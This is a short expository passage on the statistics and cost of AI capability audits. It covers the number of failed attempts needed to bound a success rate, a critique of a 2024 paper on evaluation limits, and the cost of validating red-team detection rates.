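An auditor can test a claim that a system's success rate on a defined pool is below a threshold, under stated conditions. The cost rises in proportion as the threshold falls. The table assumes independent attempts with no successes, at two illustrative prices:

| Claim about the success rate | Attempts | At 1 cent each | At $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|
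| Below 1% | 299 | $3 | $60,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $30 | $600,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $300 | $6 million |

Writing and grading short questions will cost far more than running the system on them. For long tasks, it may be impractical to show even that the success rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that the system fails on every task in the pool requires testing every task, and even that is enough only if the system gives the same result each time.

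*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capabilities. This is right about what a system might do with better prompts, better tools or further training, because no sample of attempts covers methods that nobody has tried yet. It is too sweeping for a success rate under fixed conditions, which a sample of attempts can bound from above.

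The auditor can test a narrower claim, that expert teams with a stated budget failed to bring out the capability. If each team has a 90% chance of finding the capability when it is there, and the teams work independently, two teams would both miss it only 1% of the time. But the auditor has to establish the 90% first. To be 95% confident that a team's detection rate is at least that high, she would need 29 successes in 29 campaigns against control systems, which would cost far more than the audit.
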